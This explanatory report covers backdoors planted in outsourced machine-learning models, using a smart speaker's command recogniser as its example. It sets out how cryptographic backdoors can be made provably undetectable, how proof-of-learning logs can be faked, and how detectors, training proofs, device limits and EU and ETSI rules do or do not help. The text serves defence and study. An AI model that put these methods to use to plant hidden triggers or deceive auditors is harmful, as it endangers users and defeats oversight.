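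Such shortcuts could explain some false alarms. Reese and colleagues looked at 12 TrojAI rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. In some rounds, the wrongly flagged models tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. Adversarial training may therefore make a clean model look backdoored. The researchers did not establish that the wrongly flagged models contained exploitable shortcuts.

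Researchers searched for patches that would fool traffic-sign models. Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models. With small patches placed on the sign itself, the highest success rates occurred only in backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Planted triggers worked almost every time.

A small trigger that works almost every time is good evidence of a planted backdoor, but an attacker can make the backdoor look like an accidental weakness by making it less reliable. Customers need protection either way, but the distinction matters a great deal to a device maker considering a lawsuit against its contractor.

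### Detectors tuned to one test

Detectors can also do well because their designers have fitted them to one set of models. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. Performance often fell sharply, even though the task was the same. The San Diego team's detectors from December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Some of Purdue's later detectors did better on models from other rounds.

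Purdue's entries for February 2021 also show how a team can overestimate its detector. Three early versions did very well on the models the organisers had published but badly on the hidden ones. The next version did better on the hidden models, though worse on the published ones. A device maker that tests a detector only on backdoors planted by its own engineers could make the same mistake.

TrojAI did not cover audio or speech, so the device maker would have to estimate the false-alarm rate itself by training clean recognisers and running the detector on them. If the detector flagged 5 of 100 clean recognisers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 1.6% to 11%. The contractor's models might also differ from the device maker's in ways that change the false-alarm rate.

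### Why most alarms may be false

Even accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

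About half the models in a typical TrojAI round had backdoors, so 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real there. The next table keeps the catch rate at 95% and varies the false-alarm rate and the share of models with backdoors.

| Models with a backdoor | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
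| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. One in 1,000 may well be too high, since no confirmed attack is publicly known. A device maker with a specific reason to distrust its contractor should start from a higher figure.

Running a second detector helps less if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first. If two detectors with these error rates made their mistakes independently, alarms from both would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1.9% to about 26%. But TrojAI's results suggest that detectors' mistakes overlap, since some clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams. A better response to an alarm is to collect a different kind of evidence, for example by playing the candidate trigger to the device in a real room.

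On the same assumptions, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing a backdoor. That figure depends on the detector catching 95% of the backdoors attackers actually use. If the contractor has run the same detector and adjusted the backdoor until the model passed, the device maker learns almost nothing from a pass.

### What "undetectable" means

Better detectors might overcome some of these problems, but cryptography can be used to prove, under certain assumptions, that no practical detector can find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions and constructions of such backdoors. In its example, a bank outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The trainer can later sell customers a tiny change to their applications, such as different final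 digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

Suppose honest training produces a classifier h, with answers +1 and −1, while dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Let D be a detector that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|.

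The detector in the example above, with a 95% catch rate and 5% false alarms, has an advantage of 0.90. A detector that guesses has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power.

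In the black-box version of this definition, the detector can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that in the white-box version, the detector also has every weight and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a detector with full access can also run any black-box test.

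### A trigger that requires a secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

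An engineer would have to forge a digital signature to find a triggered input by testing. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the engineer make new ones. The backdoor construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the checker is hidden from someone who examines the model. An auditor might recognise it in the weights or architecture and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. Fine-tuning may not remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

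### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

Their white-box construction applies to a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. Such a model computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, and

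cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu).

If u is 0.1, for instance, the cosine goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the model's output does too.

A contractor can plant a backdoor by running the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampering only with how the random numbers are generated. To detect this, an engineer would have to distinguish the contractor's numbers from truly random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in general lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Even a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the program correctly would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

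Anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the backdoor's key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner little that others can't get.

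Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for random networks with one hidden layer of ordinary (ReLU) neurons. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a few coordinates that share a faint pattern in very noisy data.

### Extensions to larger networks

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to larger neural networks and language models in 2024. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs in this construction, and the method is far too inefficient for practical use.

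Bogdanov and colleagues' construction works for networks with many layers. The first layer multiplies the n numbers in the input by a fixed random matrix to produce m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The attacker chooses a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and draws the matrix so that multiplying z by it gives almost zero. The model then gives nearly the same output for an input x and for x + z. In one test with n = 100 and m = 10, multiplying the secret list by the matrix gave a result of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list that three search algorithms found without the secret gave a result of length 0.03.

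No detector can have an advantage much above √(m/n), no matter how much computing power it uses, but this limit is small only when the first layer discards most of the input. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, m was 256 and n was 784, so √(m/n) was 0.57 even before including constants and logarithmic factors. At that size, the theorem gives little assurance that a backdoor would go undetected.

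This theorem also doesn't cover ordinary classifiers. They have few outputs, so some later layer usually has to discard information, which the proof doesn't allow. With this backdoor, the attacker can also only make two different inputs look alike to the model, and can't choose an answer such as "unlock".

Two papers from May 2026 study backdoors in models closer to those companies use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary and colleagues, applies the sparse-pattern idea to already trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Eggen and colleagues, also targets modern image classifiers, and its backdoors withstood several repairs in experiments. The second paper also describes earlier language-model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, even with access to the weights, although an auditor might still notice that something is there.

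| Construction | Models covered | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (black-box only) | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Unproven, but much of cryptography depends on it |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random cosine features | Short vectors in general lattices are hard to find | Unproven, with no efficient method publicly known |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer with random weights | Sparse patterns in noise are hard to find | Unproven, and still in use in 2026 research |
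| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the conditions above | Lattice problems are hard, so that others can't find the secret | As for random Fourier features |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks containing scrambled programs | Secure obfuscation exists | Plausible, but impractical |

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptographers studied the lattice assumptions extensively while choosing encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. But nobody has proved that the underlying lattice problems are hard. If someone found an efficient way to solve them, the guarantees that depend on their hardness would no longer hold.

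### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor that they can't detect. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed doing this by adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. If the trigger is much smaller than the noise, it can no longer have much effect. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise is used can choose a larger trigger.

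Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan went further in 2024, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods work out the right answer for one input from the model's answers to other, randomised inputs. Suppose the correct function f is linear. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

If f(x) = 3x and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 5, the defender can pick r = 7 at random and compute f(12) − f(7) = 36 − 21 = 15 without querying the model at 5. Repeating this with other values of r guards against an occasional wrong answer. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or know whether a backdoor exists, but the method works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that the relation between a sound and the word "unlock" has such a pattern.

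In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also from 2024, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu asked when defence is possible at all. They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function's answer at a trigger input but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. Crucially, the attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random.

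Under that condition, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Roughly, the defender can learn what the answer should be and compare it with the function's answer. Some classes that are harder to learn also allow a defence. But for general programs of reasonable size, the researchers show that no efficient defence exists if secure obfuscation does. The contractor in the example chooses the secret sound, so the condition that makes defence possible doesn't hold.

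### What the theorems mean for a command recogniser

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor in a small command recogniser is undetectable to an engineer who has the weights. Developers normally train every layer of such a recogniser, whereas the white-box proofs for random features depend on layers that stay random. The device maker also fixed the architecture, which leaves the contractor no obvious place for a signature checker or a scrambled program. The proofs describe what happens as models grow, so they give no estimate of how many hours it would take to search one small network.

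Bogdanov and colleagues' method would also be hard for an attacker to use here. To keep √(m/n) at 0.05, the first layer would have to reduce the recogniser's roughly 400 input numbers to one, and no model could recognise 12 commands from that one number.

A backdoor triggered by a signature is also harder to activate through sound. The signature has to match the rest of the input, and echoes and noise in a kitchen change both the speech and the signature before they reach the model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger tolerate some changes, but they did not test it through a loudspeaker.

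The black-box result is more relevant in practice. A device maker that can only play sounds to a compiled recogniser has no general way to rule out a backdoor, however many sounds it tries. Access to the full-precision weights allows many more tests, but no theorem rules out or guarantees their success on a model this small. In experiments, detection has failed on unreliable backdoors that used no cryptography.

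## Contracts, provenance and limits on the device

A device maker can't certify that a recogniser it buys has no backdoor. Pogorelec quotes the Microsoft researcher Papailiopoulos: "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". But the maker can make a backdoor harder to plant and less useful to whoever planted it. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards, such as careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin and monitoring in use, because no single one is enough.

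### Keeping control of the training

The device maker gains most by choosing the training data itself. Its contract could require the contractor to train only on the 100,000 recordings it supplies, to name any base model and its exact version, and to hand over the training code and a log of the run. If the device maker keeps a checksum of every recording, it can check the log for added or altered recordings.

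If the device maker bought its recordings, they may already contain poison. The maker can check the labels by comparing them with the output of a recogniser from another source. Suppose the dataset contains the example's 1,000 false "unlock" recordings among about 8,300 genuine ones. A recogniser with 95% accuracy would flag about 420 of the correct labels and nearly all of the false ones. An employee could listen to those roughly 1,420 one-second clips in under half an hour. The check would miss poisoned recordings that have correct labels.

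A command recogniser is small enough for the device maker to repeat the whole training run, probably within hours on one graphics processor. If it ships the weights from its own run, any edits the contractor made to the weights never reach customers. An engineer still has to read the training code, because such code often mixes noise into recordings as it loads them, and one short line could also mix in the secret sound and change the label. The device maker should also choose the random seed, since a contractor who controls the random numbers could use them to hide a backdoor.

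### Rerunning part of the training

Repeating the training of a large speech model may cost too much. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only a sample. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples it used, their checksums and the training settings. To check one interval, the verifier loads the saved weights Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and compares its result, W′ₜ₊ₖ, with the next saved weights. The interval passes if

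distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ is necessary because hardware and software introduce small differences even between honest runs.

Suppose the contractor fine-tunes a speech model with 95 million weights on the 100,000 recordings, in batches of 100, and goes through the data 30 times. Saving the weights every 100 steps produces 300 checkpoints of about 380 megabytes each, or 114 gigabytes in total. If the device maker repeats one 100-step interval from each pass, it redoes a tenth of the training. By Jia and colleagues' formula, it needs about 96% of the recordings (1 − 0.9³⁰) for this.

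The base model needs its own proof, as does any model it came from. A contractor that starts from a public model can supply this proof only if the publisher kept the necessary records.

Jia and colleagues designed the method to show that a trainer had done the work of training a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. It does not check whether the training data is harmless. If the contractor openly lists all 101,000 recordings, including the 1,000 poisoned ones, every interval passes because the log is accurate. The device maker would notice the poison only by comparing the checksums with its own list or by examining the data.

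A contractor could also list only the clean recordings but secretly train on the poisoned ones too. The device maker's rerun would produce different weights, but if each batch contained only one poisoned recording, the difference might be smaller than the tolerance δ. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance. A small edit to the final weights might pass for the same reason.

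Researchers have also found ways to fake a whole log. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes one in which the attacker invents checkpoints on a straight line between some starting weights and the finished model, with neighbours less than δ apart. The attacker then alters the training examples until a training step hardly moves the weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the attacker could choose a large k. In one test, it failed once they cut k and δ tenfold.

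Fang and colleagues' attacks work across different settings and need a fraction of the computing power of earlier ones. They also find that because the original method checks only the largest updates, an attacker can steer the verifier towards chosen intervals. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. Their attacks concern stolen models, but a contractor might use similar methods to produce a clean-looking log for a backdoored one.

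The device maker should therefore pick random intervals to check only after making the contractor sign the log. Even so, if the contractor used poison in 10 of the 300 intervals, a random check of 30 would miss all 10 about 34% of the time.

A contractor may refuse to hand over a log that reveals its methods. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using such logs to check what data a developer used, and suggests outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy.

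### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the contractor prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It gives a mathematical guarantee, where proof-of-learning accepts an approximate match, but it requires a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training takes far more computation, often involves randomness, and has steps that each depend on the last.

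*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that trains only a small set of weights added to a language model, which makes the proof roughly ten times smaller than one for training all the weights. Proving one training step still took about 17 or 31 seconds, depending on how many weights were added. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days if the contractor proved them one after another. The device maker could easily check the final 4-megabyte proof, which took a laptop under a fifth of a second.

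Such a proof can rule out secret changes to the weights after training, but like an honest log, it can't show whether the training data was poisoned. If the contractor commits to 101,000 recordings that include the poisoned ones and trains on them as agreed, the proof will be valid and the model will still contain the backdoor.

Buyers also need to check what a proof covers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a particular set of weights, with a declared architecture, reaches a stated score on public data. The trainer can't swap the weights or lie about the score. This makes an acceptance test more trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

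ZkAudit, a system that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also covers, may be more useful after delivery. The contractor commits to its data and weights, and an auditor can later ask for calculations on them. If a search found a suspicious sound, the device maker could ask how many training recordings contained it, without seeing the recordings.

### Signatures and bills of materials

On delivery, the contractor can sign the model file with a secret key, and the device maker can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. The check therefore detects a file swapped by an intruder, unless the intruder also stole the key. It doesn't protect against a dishonest contractor, who can sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

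A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, defines one for software as "a formal record containing details and supply chain relationships of components". A useful list for a model would name the base model, datasets, training code and compiler, with a checksum for each. If somebody later discovered a backdoor in a public speech model, the device maker could quickly identify which of its products used that version. But the contractor writes the list and may leave something out.

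The table assumes that the contractor trained on data the device maker supplied.

| Source of the backdoor | Device maker repeats the training and ships the result | Cryptographic proof of training on the agreed data | Contractor's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor secretly adds recordings | Keeps it out | Exposes it | No help |
| Data seller poisoned the agreed recordings | No help | No help | No help |
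| Contractor edits the weights after training | Keeps it out | Exposes it | No help |
| Publisher backdoored the base model | No help | No help, unless the proof covers the base model | No help |
| Intruder swaps the signed file | Keeps it out | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Compiler adds a backdoor | No help | No help | No help |

### Limits on the device

A backdoor is of little use to a burglar if unlocking the door requires something besides the recogniser's output, such as a PIN. With a random four-digit PIN and three attempts, a guesser succeeds 3 times in 10,000. If an online video triggered the backdoor in speakers controlling 20,000 such doors and played three PIN guesses to each, about six doors would open.

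Ordinary code outside the bought-in model should check the PIN. A contractor can train a recogniser to output "unlock", but can't train it to output a number the customer will choose later. Checking the user's voice is a weaker second factor, especially if the same contractor supplies the voice-matching model. Visitors can overhear a spoken PIN, so asking the owner to approve the request on a phone is safer still, and this also suits payments.

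Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises granting AI agents only the permissions they need, restricting their outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. A speaker could follow similar rules. It might let anyone lock the door by voice but require confirmation to unlock it, and refuse purchases above a small sum. These limits also protect against inaudible commands and honest mistakes, so they are worth having even if the model has no backdoor.

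The speaker should log every "unlock" with the time, the model's score and, if the customer agrees, the recording. The recording matters most, because an engineer who plays it may hear somebody say "stop" and so learn that the model misclassified the word. A thousand one-second recordings take only 32 megabytes. Keeping them on the device and deleting them after a month would reduce the risk to privacy.

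The device maker can detect a mass attack from the logs of many homes. If a million speakers each unlock a door once a day, they average about 700 unlocks a minute, so 20,000 extra in one minute would be obvious. The maker's server could then switch off voice unlocking everywhere. A single burglary would not show up in these totals.

The device maker needs a way to replace the model. Going back to the previous version may not help, because the same contractor probably made it. The device maker should be able to disable the "unlock" command while the others keep working. It should also keep its own copies of the recordings, training code and full-precision weights, so that another company can build a replacement if the contractor has gone out of business.

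### Two recognisers that must agree

The device maker could buy a second recogniser from another contractor and treat a command as "unlock" only if both models do. Suppose each is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent. When a customer says "unlock", both are right

0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94,

or 94% of the time. If each recogniser spreads its errors evenly over the 11 wrong answers, it mistakes another command for "unlock" 0.03 / 11, or about 0.27%, of the time. The table also assumes that the secret sound works on 98% of commands in a backdoored model and has no effect on an honest one.

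| Event | One recogniser | Two that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker accepts a genuine "unlock" | 97% | 94% |
| Speaker mistakes another command for "unlock" | 1 in 367 | 1 in 134,000 |
| Secret sound works, with a backdoor in one model | 98% | 0.27% |
| Secret sound works, with the same trigger in both models | 98% | 96% |

If a second model had to confirm each "unlock" command, a customer who unlocks the door once a day would have to repeat the command about every 17 days instead of every 33, but a backdoor in one model would no longer be enough to open the door. The second model needs to run only when the first detects "unlock", so most commands would take no longer. It can also be very simple, since it only has to detect whether somebody said "unlock", and the device maker might be able to train it in-house.

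The protection fails if both models have the same backdoor. This could happen if both contractors adapted the same poisoned base model, bought recordings from the same dishonest seller or quietly hired the same subcontractor. The code that compares the two answers is another weak point if it comes from one supplier's software kit, and so is a compiler used for both models. The contracts should therefore require each contractor to name its base model, data sources and subcontractors.

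The device maker can look for shared errors by counting how many of its roughly 9,167 other recordings both models label "unlock". If the models' mistakes were independent, the maker would expect none. Ten would show that the models share a weakness, but the cause might be harmless, because honest recognisers also tend to fail on the same difficult recordings, such as mumbled or noisy ones.

Requiring the two models to agree doesn't stop an attacker who plays the word "unlock" itself, audibly or by ultrasound. Both models would correctly recognize the word, so the smart speaker still needs to require the PIN.

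### Law and standards in December 2026

European laws and voluntary standards are relevant to the smart speaker example, but none sets a test for hidden behaviour in a model's weights. The newest standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a backdoor in the weights? |
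|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Probably, as a vulnerability of the product |
| ETSI EN 304 223, for AI models and systems | Adopted on 8 December 2025, voluntary | Partly, through rules on poisoned data and suppliers |
| ETSI EN 303 645, for consumer connected devices | 2024 edition, voluntary | Only indirectly |
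| UK product security regime | In force since 29 April 2024 | Its specific requirements don't |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | 2025 edition, guidance only | It describes the attack but imposes no duty |

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that those components don't compromise the product's security. A model compiled into a program seems to be such a component. It is less clear whether a bare file of weights is one, because the Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". The Act defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of the product that a cyber threat can exploit. On a plain reading, that includes a backdoor wherever it is stored.

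Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that manufacturers report once, through a single platform. The duty to report depends on "reliable evidence" of exploitation, which may be hard to get when the only trace is an ordinary-looking "unlock" in a log. A manufacturer that finds a backdoor through its own laboratory tests doesn't have to send the early warning if there is no sign that anyone has used it.

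Buying the same model as another company doesn't automatically create a duty to report a flaw in it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The guidance is not binding, though Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says regulators are expected to follow it for consistency.

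The Act also requires manufacturers to report a vulnerable component to whoever makes or maintains it. In the example, that is the contractor, who may have planted the backdoor, so the device maker would be wise to save the evidence before making the report.

Speakers already on sale fall under the reporting duties. But TechInformed reports that the wider requirements will generally apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. For newer products, the support period must reflect how long customers are likely to use them, and be at least five years unless that expected use is shorter. The legal blog Alston Privacy notes that smart-home assistants also face stricter assessment because they belong to the Act's "important" category.

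ETSI's AI standard fits the example more closely. It treats the contractor as a "developer" and the device maker as a "system operator". Both must carry out due diligence on outside components and limit the AI system's permissions to what it needs. The contractor must publish checksums for the model's components and document where public training data came from. The standard says that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". It also requires companies to rerun evaluations on released models they plan to use, but repeating an ordinary accuracy test would miss the trigger again. Its definition of data poisoning doesn't cover weights edited by hand.

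ETSI's older standard for connected devices covers areas such as passwords, secure updates and software integrity. A speaker that checks the signature on its software can meet the integrity provisions while running a backdoored model. The UK regime requires makers to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. The last two would help customers after somebody found a backdoor, but a maker could comply with all three without examining the model.
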